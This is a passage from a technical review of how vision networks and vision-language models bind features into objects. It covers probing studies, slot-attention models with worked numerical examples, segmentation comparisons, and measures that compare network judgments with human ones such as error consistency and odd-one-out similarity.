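| MAE | 61% | 77% |
| CLIP | 61% | 75% |
| Trained on labels | 59% | 63% |

Position and category therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for the first four networks. MAE did as well as any of them, although Li and colleagues and Singal found its binding signal weak. They probed the embeddings, while much of MAE's information about individual objects seems easier to see in a few attention heads. This also makes its Gestalt-like activity less puzzling.

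### Where the patches of one object look

The clearest sign of grouping was that patches of one object tended to draw information from nearly the same average position, even when they looked different. *Objects as Addresses* calls this position a patch's "address" and weights the average by how much information the patch takes from each source patch. A patch that takes half its information from column 4 and half from column 6 has an address in column 5. In photographs of several people, two body parts of the same person had closer addresses in one DINOv2 head than the same two parts of different people 93.5% of the time. The embeddings of the same-person pair were more similar 65.1% of the time.

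The researchers also pasted identical copies of a zebra onto one background. Each copy had its own address, and when they moved one copy, its address moved too, while the other's barely changed. They found this at layer 10 of 12, so late layers can still distinguish identical objects. In Li's larger DINOv2, the representations of the two cars had merged by the last layer. The studies used different networks and measures, but their results suggest that the information separating identical objects may remain in attention after it becomes hard to find in the embeddings.

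Finally, they edited the head's query for a patch on one person, replacing the part that determines where the patch attends with the same part from a patch on another person. The first patch then attended mostly to the second person. A random edit of the same size left its attention largely unchanged. This shows that the replaced part of the query controls the head's attention, but later heads still favoured the first person. The researchers conclude that the edit doesn't change an identity carried through the whole network. They didn't test its effect on the network's output.

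An older paper, *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2022), tested whether networks group dots and lines as people do. For people, adding the same dot to two pictures can make them easier to tell apart, because the dots then form new patterns, such as lines at different angles. The paper measured whether extra dots and lines also moved the pictures' embeddings further apart. Across 16 networks, it found no grouping effect in the early or middle layers. CNNs showed a humanlike effect for simple dot patterns, but only at the output. The measure uses the whole embedding, so it could miss a grouping signal that makes up only a small part of it.

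The third of the five requirements is that a network groups the regions of one object and separates two objects of the same kind. Many ViTs seem to meet it in part. They contain information about individual objects that position and category can't explain, but this information is far from perfect, and there is little evidence so far that it affects how the models label images.

### What a probe can and cannot show

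A probe can find information that the network never uses. A powerful probe may also learn to solve the task by combining simple features in the embeddings, such as colour and position, even if the network has never combined them.

Researchers can check a probe's result with a control task, training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own ability to learn more than the information in the network. Researchers can also repeat the test on a network with random weights. *Objects as Addresses* reports that in an untrained network, the part of the query that determines where a patch attends hardly distinguished individual objects. Neither check shows that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and see whether its output changes.

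A failed probe can be just as misleading. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) used pictures with one small target among 10 to 50 other shapes. The probe had to identify the target's combination of colour and shape, such as a red triangle, from six possibilities. Each picture had a second version in which the target had changed, and the probe had to get both right, which guessing would achieve 1 time in 36, or 2.8%.

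The researchers used one frozen image network, SigLIP, and changed only how the probe combined its patch embeddings. The probe got 3.5% of the pairs right with a plain average of all the embeddings, and 93.5% with a weighted average that could focus on a few patches. The target was about one patch wide, so it overlapped at most four of the 729 patches. If only those patches change, the plain average changes by 4/729, or about 0.5%, of their average change, and the other shapes easily mask this.

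In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put a number on the information that a probe can recover:

share recovered = 1 − (uncertainty left after reading the embeddings / uncertainty beforehand)

Each picture contained 18 coloured shapes. The uncertainty about which of 64 combinations of colour and shape were present was 39.9 bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A probe on DINOv2's class token left 20.6 bits unresolved, so it recovered about 48% of the information. A probe on all the patches left 3.1 bits and recovered 92%. With a linear probe, the class token yielded 14%. These figures are therefore lower limits, since a better probe might recover more.

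### Binding in vision-language models

A VLM answers in words, so researchers can see its binding errors directly. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 a search task from psychology. In the easy version, the models could use colour alone to find a green circle among red circles. They were right every time, with up to 50 other shapes present. In the hard version, they had to combine colour and shape to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number rose.

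The models could reliably count up to about five objects, but not more. They counted better when the objects all had different colours and shapes than when they were all alike. This suggests that similar objects interfered with one another, so the number of objects wasn't the only problem. When the models described a whole scene, they made more mistakes if many objects shared a colour or shape. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could report a yellow X.

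In one task, the models had to name the colours and shapes of three pairs of objects. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% when each pair was in a separate image. It could evidently recognise the features, and had trouble only when it had to assign them to objects within one crowded picture. These models date from 2023 and 2024, however, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a test for photographs that contain several objects of the same kind, such as wolves or people. The model might have to name the clothing colour of one person in a row. Unlike an ordinary accuracy score, the test separates answers that match a neighbour's clothing from other wrong answers, because only the former suggest that the model detected a colour correctly but attached it to the wrong person.

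In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked for the mechanism behind correct answers. They found that VLMs track objects with a kind of spatial index, which represents an object's location regardless of what the object is. They traced binding errors to failures of this index.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied where the index comes from. They showed five VLMs three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They then replaced the embeddings of the left and right squares with embeddings of squares that had the same colours but were on the opposite sides in another picture. Replacing only the patches on the squares didn't reliably change the answer. When the researchers also replaced the strips of background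 around the squares, the models gave the colour on the wrong side. The answer therefore depended on information about the objects' order that the image network had spread well beyond the objects themselves.

When Cui and colleagues removed the order from the image embeddings, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Further exchanges showed that the language model was rebuilding the order in its middle layers. This second mechanism appears to act mainly as a backup.

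The image network's signal also affects answers about ordinary photographs. The researchers strengthened it in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, and asked the model questions such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. Accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, compared with 65% when they strengthened random directions instead. The 82% is somewhat inflated because they chose the strength separately for each question, but accuracy still improved when they set the strength in advance using other photographs.

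These experiments come closer to the fifth requirement than the probes do, because changing the internal signal changes the model's answer. But that signal represents the order of separate objects, so the experiments don't show that the model groups the patches of each object, or that it could represent two overlapping wolves separately.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied why binding goes wrong. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the embedding of a green T partly resembled those of other green letters and other Ts. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mostly to objects that shared either its colour or its shape. People avoid this interference by looking at objects one at a time, so the researchers trained the model to do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering.

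For comparison, they trained another copy to answer directly. Both copies learned to find a single target almost perfectly. On pictures with several targets, which should have been easier, only the copy that listed the objects still did well. In a counting task, both copies trained on pictures with up to 10 objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the copy that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy, while the other still did well.

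The copy that listed the objects also attended more to the target and much less to similar objects. In Molmo, a VLM that had already learned to point, Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. The model then tended to write the second object's coordinates, so its attention helped determine which object it reported.

Pointing removed the binding errors in these artificial search and counting tasks. With real photographs, it also helped the model count larger groups, but both copies struggled even with group sizes they had trained on. The method needs a written list of the objects in every training picture. A program can produce such lists for coloured letters, but Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt this would be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

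## Models trained to represent objects separately

Object-centric learning tries to avoid the work of labeling the objects in every training picture. The network is designed to represent objects separately, usually in a small set of vectors called slots. Training then pushes each slot to represent one object, without using object labels.

Researchers expected separate object representations to help networks generalise to new combinations of objects. Suppose a network has only seen pictures of one wolf beside one sled. If it mixes both objects into a single embedding, a picture of three wolves produces an unfamiliar pattern. A network that gives each object its own slot, with the same format for every slot, can represent the three wolves as three vectors of a familiar kind. Separate vectors should also protect the wolf's representation from changes in the background, and give a reasoning system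 distinct items to count and compare. However, there is little evidence for these benefits. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, found a consistent lack of evidence that such models learn from fewer examples or help to identify causes.

### Slot Attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. Any slot can hold any object, whereas each capsule in a capsule network specialises in one type. The method works as follows:

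1. An encoder, such as a CNN, turns the image into one embedding per patch.
2. Each slot starts as a random vector. All slots draw from the same distribution, whose centre and spread the network learns.
3. The network computes a score for how well each patch matches each slot.
4. For each patch, it turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
5. Each slot receives a weighted mean of the patches, with its shares as the weights.
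6. A small recurrent network combines this mean with the slot's old vector to produce the new one. Steps 3 to 6 then repeat, for three rounds during training.

The fourth step makes the slots compete. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 across the patches, so two slots could both take in the whole wolf. Here, a larger share of a patch for one slot leaves less for the others:

share of patch i for slot j = exp(score of i with j) / sum over all slots of exp(score of i with that slot)

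The slots also need to start from different random vectors. They all follow the same rules, so two slots that started with the same vector would get the same shares in every round and never separate.

Take two slots and three patches, and let each patch have a single value, its brightness.

| Patch | Value | Score with slot 1 | Score with slot 2 | Share for slot 1 | Share for slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
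| Wolf's ear | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Wolf's flank | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Snow | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Total | | | | 1.73 | 1.27 |

For the ear, slot 1's share is exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(0)] = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The weighted means are

slot 1: (0.88 × 2 + 0.73 × 3 + 0.12 × 9) / 1.73 = 2.9

slot 2: (0.12 × 2 + 0.27 × 3 + 0.88 × 9) / 1.27 = 7.1

After the update, slot 1 is close to the two wolf patches and slot 2 is closer to the snow. If similar values produce high scores, slot 1 will take a larger share of the flank in the next round.

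During training, a decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, which gives the slot's weight at every pixel. At each pixel, the weights add up to 1 across the slots. The decoder uses these weights to combine the pictures into one image, and the loss is the squared difference between that image and the original. A slot can hold only limited information, so using it for pixels that go together, such as those of one red cube, is efficient.

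### Scoring the separation

Researchers compare the slots' masks with the true outlines of the objects, mostly using two scores. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) checks, for pairs of pixels, whether the masks and the outlines agree that the two pixels belong together. It then corrects for luck:

ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (perfect agreement − agreement expected by chance)

On the adjusted Rand index (ARI), random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1, or 100 as a percentage. Most papers report the foreground ARI (FG-ARI), which counts only pixels on objects.

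On computer-drawn scenes of up to six simple solids, Locatello and colleagues' model scored 98.8. With more slots, it also separated objects well in scenes of up to ten, which supports part of the hope about generalisation. It scored 91.3 on coloured flat shapes but only 69.4 on white shapes against black. Colour evidently helped a lot, but the white shapes are also harder to separate because no boundary is visible where they overlap. The researchers expected the model to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds.

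The other common score is mean best overlap, which is the largest overlap between each outlined object and any mask, averaged over the objects. Overlap is the area that the object and mask share, divided by the total area they cover together.

Both scores have weaknesses. FG-ARI ignores the background, so a mask that covers the wolf and half the snow scores as well as one that follows the wolf's outline. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues point out in *When Slots Compete* (2026) that FG-ARI also tends to favour masks that lump objects together. One likely reason is that large objects account for most of the pixel pairs that the score compares. Cutting a 1,000-pixel wolf in half wrongly separates 250,000 pairs, while merging the whole wolf with a 50-pixel bird wrongly joins only 50,000.

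Mean best overlap can be lenient in the opposite direction. If one slot covers a wolf's head, which is a fifth of the wolf's area, and another covers the rest, the wolf still scores 80%. Neither score measures what information a slot contains about the wolf.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

Slot Attention failed on ordinary photographs, where its masks formed patterns unrelated to the objects. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) suggests that the training target, reconstructing pixels, caused this. A network can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, but that does little to help it separate objects unless each has its own colour.

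The paper's model, DINOSAUR, therefore rebuilds the embeddings of a frozen DINO network instead of the pixels:

loss = squared difference between the rebuilt embeddings and DINO's embeddings

DINO's embeddings vary less within an object than pixels do. A wolf's dark ear and pale flank differ in color but have more similar embeddings, so one slot can account for both more easily. On PASCAL VOC, whose photographs often show one large object, mean best overlap rose from about 25% with Slot Attention to 44% with DINOSAUR. On COCO's more crowded photographs, it rose from about 17% to 32%.

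Two further tests support the explanation. Slot Attention produced stripes when it had a DINO encoder but still had to rebuild pixels. A new CNN encoder trained to rebuild DINO's embeddings did about as well as the frozen DINO encoder. MAE's embeddings also worked as targets, with the same overlap as DINO's and an FG-ARI three points lower, even though probes had found little binding information in them.

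The slots are only partly responsible for how well DINOSAUR separates objects, because some of the separation was already easy to extract from DINO's embeddings. A standard clustering method applied directly to those embeddings did better than two earlier slot models, though not as well as DINOSAUR.

DINOSAUR also doesn't reliably separate two objects of the same category. The researchers compared two decoders. One rebuilds the embeddings from each slot separately and then combines the results, and the other, a transformer, uses all the slots together. They scored the masks against outlines of individual objects and against outlines that join all objects of one category.

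| Photographs | Decoder | Overlap with individual objects | Overlap with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Separate slots | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | Transformer | 44.0% | 51.2% |
| COCO | Separate slots | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| COCO | Transformer | 31.6% | 39.7% |

The transformer decoder scores higher in both columns, but its masks fit categories much better than individuals. It often puts related objects in the same slot, so two wolves might well share one. The other decoder separates individuals better, although its masks fit less tightly. So a network with a slot for each object can still fail the third requirement, and how often it fails depends partly on the decoder.

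### Masks without slots

Rubinstein and colleagues asked whether models need slots to separate objects. They tested two segmentation models, which learn to outline things from images paired with masks. High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) was trained on 151,000 images and Segment Anything (SAM) on 11 million. The test scenes, from the MOVi datasets, show realistic scanned objects against detailed backgrounds. MOVi-C scenes contain 3 to 10 objects, and MOVi-E scenes contain 11 to 23.

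| Model | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: best overlap | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6% | 67.6 | 26.4% |
| DINOSAUR (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5% | 71.1 | 24.2% |
| FT-DINOSAUR (slots, encoder also trained) | 73.3 | 44.2% | 71.1 | 29.9% |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4% | 87.2 | 63.8% |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5% | 84.7 | 69.7% |

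Neither segmentation model had trained on these datasets. Their advantage is largest in overlap, which suggests that the slots often find roughly the right object but outline it badly.

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the field has largely met its goal of obtaining separate object representations. The results support this for anyone who just needs the objects separated. They don't show whether a network can discover objects without being shown any, because HQES and SAM were trained on object masks. The researchers reply that learning needn't be strictly unsupervised, since infants also have motion and depth to guide them. Still images do lack those cues, but motion and depth provide much weaker guidance than finished outlines.

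They then tested whether separating objects helps when backgrounds are misleading. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each masked object, places it on a grey background, enlarges it and gives it to a classifier such as CLIP. OCCAM then picks the cut-out that shows the main object. One version picks the cut-out with the highest average certainty across several classifiers. The other uses the correct label and picks the cut-out for which the classifier gives that label the highest probability.

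The table shows results for CLIP with HQES masks. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the score is accuracy on the hardest group of images, such as water birds on land.

| Test | Whole image | Cut-out chosen without the label | Cut-out chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
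| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The last column is a best case, unachievable in practice. It also gives the classifier several attempts, because a cut-out of the wrong thing counts as a success if it happens to produce the right label. Rubinstein and colleagues present it as a way to evaluate the masks separately from the method of choosing between them. Without the label, the gain on Waterbirds is only three points, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 falls. The large gain on ImageNet-D remains, so masks can help when the background is very misleading.

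On the CounterAnimals dataset, CLIP scored 15 points higher on animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, than on the same kinds of animal elsewhere. The gap was still 8.5 points when the animals were cut out from their backgrounds, so more than half of it may come from the second set of pictures being harder for reasons other than background.

A clean mask isn't a concept of the object, though. Once HQES has cut out the wolf, CLIP still has to recognise it, and could do so from the fur alone. A perfect mask would also help the imaginary network that adds up patches of fur, because it would remove the misleading snow.

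### Asking questions about the slots

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) measured what slots contain by connecting slot models to a language model and asking it questions (*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*). They trained the system like an ordinary VLM, but used slots as the visual input. They first trained a small network on 558,000 examples to translate the slots into vectors that the language model can use. They then trained the small network and the language model together on 665,000 more examples. After that, they could run many different tests on the same system without further training.

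The researchers compared the slots with the full set of patch embeddings from DINOv2, and with random noise, to measure how well the language model does by guessing from the question. The table gives results for Qwen2-7B, the larger of two language models. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with a DINOv2 network, and mFRESA is the researchers' own model, whose slots are trained to reconstruct pixels, DINOv2 embeddings and a description of edge directions.

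| Test | Noise | DINOSAURv2 | FT-DINOSAUR | mFRESA | DINOv2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 45.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 40.3% | 56.3% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 65.1% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| OOD-CV (unusual textures and backgrounds) | 51.0% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| SugarCrepe (true caption or altered one) | 53.3% | 78.2% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 88.1% |
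| NaturalBench (paired questions and images) | 0.5% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 9.9% |

The slots did well given that the language model received only seven of them, compared with 196 patches from DINOv2. But they scored lower on every test in the table. These tests included SugarCrepe, which requires detecting swapped attributes or replaced objects, the kind of task where separate object vectors should have helped most.

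Slot models matched or beat DINOv2 on some questions about imagined changes, such as how many objects there would be if two more were added. With the smaller language model, FT-DINOSAUR scored 39.1% and DINOv2 37.0%, but with Qwen2-7B, DINOv2 beat all the slot models.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of grouping because the number of vectors differs so much. Seven slots may lose detail just because there are only seven. Comparing the slots with seven vectors made by averaging fixed blocks of the picture would better test whether dividing a scene by object helps.

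Singh and colleagues also argue that a model's score for separating objects is a poor predictor of how useful the model is. FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks of four models on COCO but did worst on general questions with the smaller language model. Across the four, the rank correlation between mask quality and accuracy was −0.2. The negative correlation is due entirely to FT-DINOSAUR, because the other three models rank in the same order on both measures. In a comparison of eight models, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50, so mask quality does seem to predict accuracy, but only weakly.

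Their most interesting measurement concerns which slots the answers depend on. For each answer, they calculated how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the output. If a question involved two objects, they took the two most influential slots and measured how well the masks of these slots covered the objects. A wrong answer scored zero:

score = average over all questions of (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × overlap

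With Qwen2-7B, mFRESA answered 71.4% of these questions correctly but scored only 15.9%. Dividing the score by the accuracy gives an average overlap of about 22% on the questions it got right. The language model often reached the right answer while depending most on slots that covered little of the relevant object. Information about the object may be spread over several slots, or the language model may be using the object's surroundings.

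This is indirect evidence about the fifth requirement, that the output depends on the representation of the object. The response to a tiny change only roughly predicts the effect of removing the slot. A second way of calculating influence gave even lower scores but ranked the models similarly. Removing the wolf's slot and then asking about the wolf would test the dependence directly.

### One car or several things

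Researchers have to choose the number of slots in advance, and this choice partly determines what the model treats as an object. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports that whether DINOSAUR splits objects into parts depends on the number of slots, and that a fixed number is often inappropriate. Given a photograph of a single car, a model with seven slots may use the spare ones to divide the car into bonnet, wheels and windows. Given a photograph of a crowded street, it may have to put several cars in one slot.

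Neither division is wrong, since a wheel is also an object. But people can see the wheel as both an object and a part of the car, which slots can't represent. If one slot covers a wheel and another covers the rest of the car, nothing marks the wheel as belonging to the car any more than to the road. Even with perfect masks, slots therefore don't meet the fourth requirement, that the network represents parts as parts of a whole.

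### Repairing the slots

One fix lets the number of slots vary with the picture. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) stores 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors learned from the whole dataset. After a first round of grouping, the model matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If two slots match the same one, it removes the duplicate, then groups the patches again with the remaining slots. In one example, an earlier model split a train into several pieces, but MetaSlot kept it whole.

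On COCO, MetaSlot improved modestly on ordinary Slot Attention, raising best overlap from 27.7% to 29.5% and FG-ARI from 38.6 to 40.3. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier method, AdaSlot, which predicts the number of slots from the image, brought no measurable improvement on real photographs. On video, MetaSlot raised FG-ARI by 18 points but best overlap by only three. The gain in best overlap is probably the better measure of the improvement, since FG-ARI tends to be higher when objects are lumped together.

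MetaSlot's method of removing duplicates could also make it confuse separate objects of the same category. Many of its prototypes seem to stand for categories, such as keyboards or umbrellas. If two wolves match the same wolf prototype, the model will treat the second as a duplicate.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots instead of deleting them. Their method measures how far two slots share the same patches:

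overlap = sum of (p × q) / sum of (p + q − p × q)

where p and q are the two slots' shares of a patch, and the sums cover all the patches. It merges the pair with the largest overlap, gives more weight to the slot with the larger total share, and repeats until no overlap exceeds a threshold. Added to DINOSAUR during training, merging raised best overlap from 44.0% to 47.8% on PASCAL VOC and from 42.4% to 48.4% on MOVi-C.

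Gains of this size call for some caution, because rebuilding the same method can shift a score by as much as many repairs do. *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (2023) reports that a re-implementation of DINOSAUR scored 36.2 in FG-ARI on COCO, while the original scored 40.5. But Chatzisavvas and colleagues also ran a control that switched off the extra slots without merging them. Overlap with categories on PASCAL VOC was then 51.2%, no better than the original, compared with 55.3% after merging. So combining the slots' information seems to matter, not just having fewer slots. A small classifier that read single slots also improved, from 80.5% to 83.0%.

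Merging can repair a split object only when the slots overlap. Suppose a wolf covers 100 patches and two slots each take half of every patch. Their overlap is 25 / 75, or one third, so they are good candidates for merging. If one slot instead takes the 20 patches of the head and the other takes the 80 patches of the body, their overlap is zero, and the method would leave the wolf in two pieces. The best combination with merging reached 49.5% best overlap on MOVi-C, well below the 65.4% of HQES.

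*MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) uses several of DINO's layers instead of only the last. It runs Slot Attention on each layer and fuses the slots whose masks agree. In one photograph of a person with a dog, the tenth layer put both in one slot, while later layers separated them but added background. The fused version gave each a single slot, whereas an earlier model had split off the dog's face. The researchers report better segmentation in nearly all settings. Like merging, this improves the boundaries between objects but adds no information about which part belongs to which whole.

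Kartik and Shah (2026), in *Light Cones for Vision*, try to represent how objects divide into parts. Their model gives each object three slots at the same position, one each for the whole object, its parts and its subparts. To keep these levels apart, it uses a measure of distance from the physics of spacetime, which treats one dimension differently from the others. This lets the model treat the step from car to wheel differently from the step from wheel to car.

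The model assigned points to the right level 48% to 66% of the time on three datasets, compared with 33% for random guessing and 8% for the same design with ordinary distance. However, the researchers state that about 67% of the points belong to the finest level. If every point counts equally, a model that always answered "subpart" would score about 67%, slightly more than the best result.

The data are also very different from photographs. They consist of two-dimensional points, always with three levels. Denser regions always belong to finer levels, and the method uses this pattern directly. Identifying a point's level also doesn't show which object it belongs to. On the dataset with the highest level score, the ARI for grouping points into objects was only 0.23. Kartik and Shah say that tests on photographs with labelled parts are still needed.

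## Comparing a model's judgments with people's

In most of the tests so far, researchers decide what a whole-object representation should do, then check whether a network does it. They can also show people and networks the same pictures and compare their mistakes, their judgments of similarity or the names they accept.

### Shared mistakes

Two observers can name objects equally well and still find different pictures hard. Error consistency measures how far they are right and wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, to lists of right and wrong answers:

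error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose a person and two models each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The expected agreement between the person and either model is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

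| | Person and model A | Person and model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66 | 72 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 8 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 72% | 84% |
| Error consistency | 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50 |

The models are equally accurate, but model B's mistakes are much more like the person's. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced the measure, explains that it is named for errors because people and CNNs are both right on most pictures, so the few errors are the most informative about how they differ. The score doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If the person calls a wolf a bear and the model calls it an oven, the picture still counts as agreement.

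Wolff and colleagues used this score to find out why Imagen, the image generator that researchers turned into a classifier, behaves so much like people. Their benchmark has 17 experiments with distorted photographs, silhouettes, sketches and cue-conflict images. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, so Wolff and colleagues also removed it from the input of an open version of CLIP.

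| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, ordinary input | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, input shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred input | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP, input passed through a learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

Shrinking the pictures raised CLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and its shape bias most of the way to Imagen's. Imagen's human-like scores therefore probably come much more from its small input than from its training as a generator. Blur had a similar effect on almost all the other models in the study.

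The explanation seems to be that people didn't get the fine detail either. The eye and the early visual system pass on little of it when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues compared their blur with measurements of human contrast sensitivity published in 1979. The blur that best fitted these measurements was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that gave the highest error consistency. Filtering the pictures directly by the human measurements gave an error consistency of 0.365. The match between the two widths is reassuring, because a width chosen by trying many on one benchmark might suit only that benchmark. The learned filter lacks this support because the researchers fitted it to all the test pictures.

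CLIP's weights were the same in every row of the table, so it learned nothing new about wolves. Its answers moved towards people's because the blur removed detail that it would otherwise have used. A score can therefore become more human without any change to the network. Some training methods may likewise raise a score mainly by making a network less sensitive to fine detail, so the same caution applies to them.

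Error consistency also depends on accuracy. If a model is right on every picture and a person is right on 72%, they agree on 72% of the pictures. This equals the expected agreement, so their error consistency is zero. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its highest possible score falls towards zero, however it recognises objects. Blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human average, which may explain some of the rise in its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37.

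Small differences in the score mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for published values and concluded that the gap between people and models is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to distinguish between models. The last three rows of the table are therefore best read as a tie.

The results for sketches were somewhat different. In *Evaluating machine comprehension of sketch meaning at different levels of abstraction*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 drawings that people made in 4 to 32 seconds, and another 8,000 made by a drawing program. They compared 12 networks with people who typed in what they saw. More accurate networks also tended to match people better on which sketches were hard to recognize. CLIP matched them best, but a sizeable gap remained. People chose from 1,854 names, while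 the networks had learned only the 128 used in the study, so their accuracies aren't comparable.

### The odd one out

The sketches showed objects from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects that researchers also use to study similarity. In these studies, a participant sees three pictures, perhaps a lizard, a leaf and a wolf, and picks the one least like the others. The objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three. The largest dataset contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.

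To get a network's answer, researchers compare the embeddings of each pair of pictures:

similarity = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + …

The two most similar pictures belong together, and the third is the odd one out. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how green the picture is and one for how animal-like it is. Let the lizard be (2, 1), the leaf (2, 0) and the wolf (0, 2).

| Pair | Similarity | Similarity with the animal number doubled |
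|---|---|---|
| Lizard and leaf | 4 | 4 |
| Lizard and wolf | 2 | 8 |
| Leaf and wolf | 0 | 0 |

At first the network picks the wolf as the odd one out. After the doubling it picks the leaf, as most people presumably would, although the embeddings contain no new information. The task therefore measures both which properties the network represents and how much weight each one carries.

People don't always agree with one another, so no model can match all their choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy on THINGS at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

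The lizard and leaf example is based on a real error by a ViT trained on labels, which embedded lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) suspected that networks do worst on such broad distinctions. To check, they collected new human judgments on sets of three things at three levels. "Coarse" sets contain three very different kinds of thing, "fine" sets contain only one kind, and "boundary" sets contain two things from one category and one from another.

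| Level | Agreement among people | Networks before alignment | Networks after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% |
| Fine | 66% | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% |
| Boundary | 89% | 70% to 94% | up to 93% |

The worst network was barely above chance on coarse sets. The best ones matched people well at category boundaries, which is close to what training on labels rewards. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks did before alignment, or slightly better.

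To align the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation to one model's embeddings. The transformation reweights and mixes the numbers in each embedding, much as the doubling did above. This brought the model's accuracy on THINGS to 61.7%, so the embeddings probably already contained much of the necessary information. The researchers then used the adjusted model to judge 10 million sets of ImageNet photographs and trained other networks to imitate its judgments. After this training, the embeddings of lizards lay near those of other animals. On coarse sets, the aligned networks could match the target answers more often than people agreed with one another, because each target was the majority's answer, which individuals often don't choose.

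Alignment also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where the networks had to learn categories from a single example each. The networks also became less certain on the sets that people took longer to answer. On coarse sets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response time rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18 before alignment.

### The properties behind the choices

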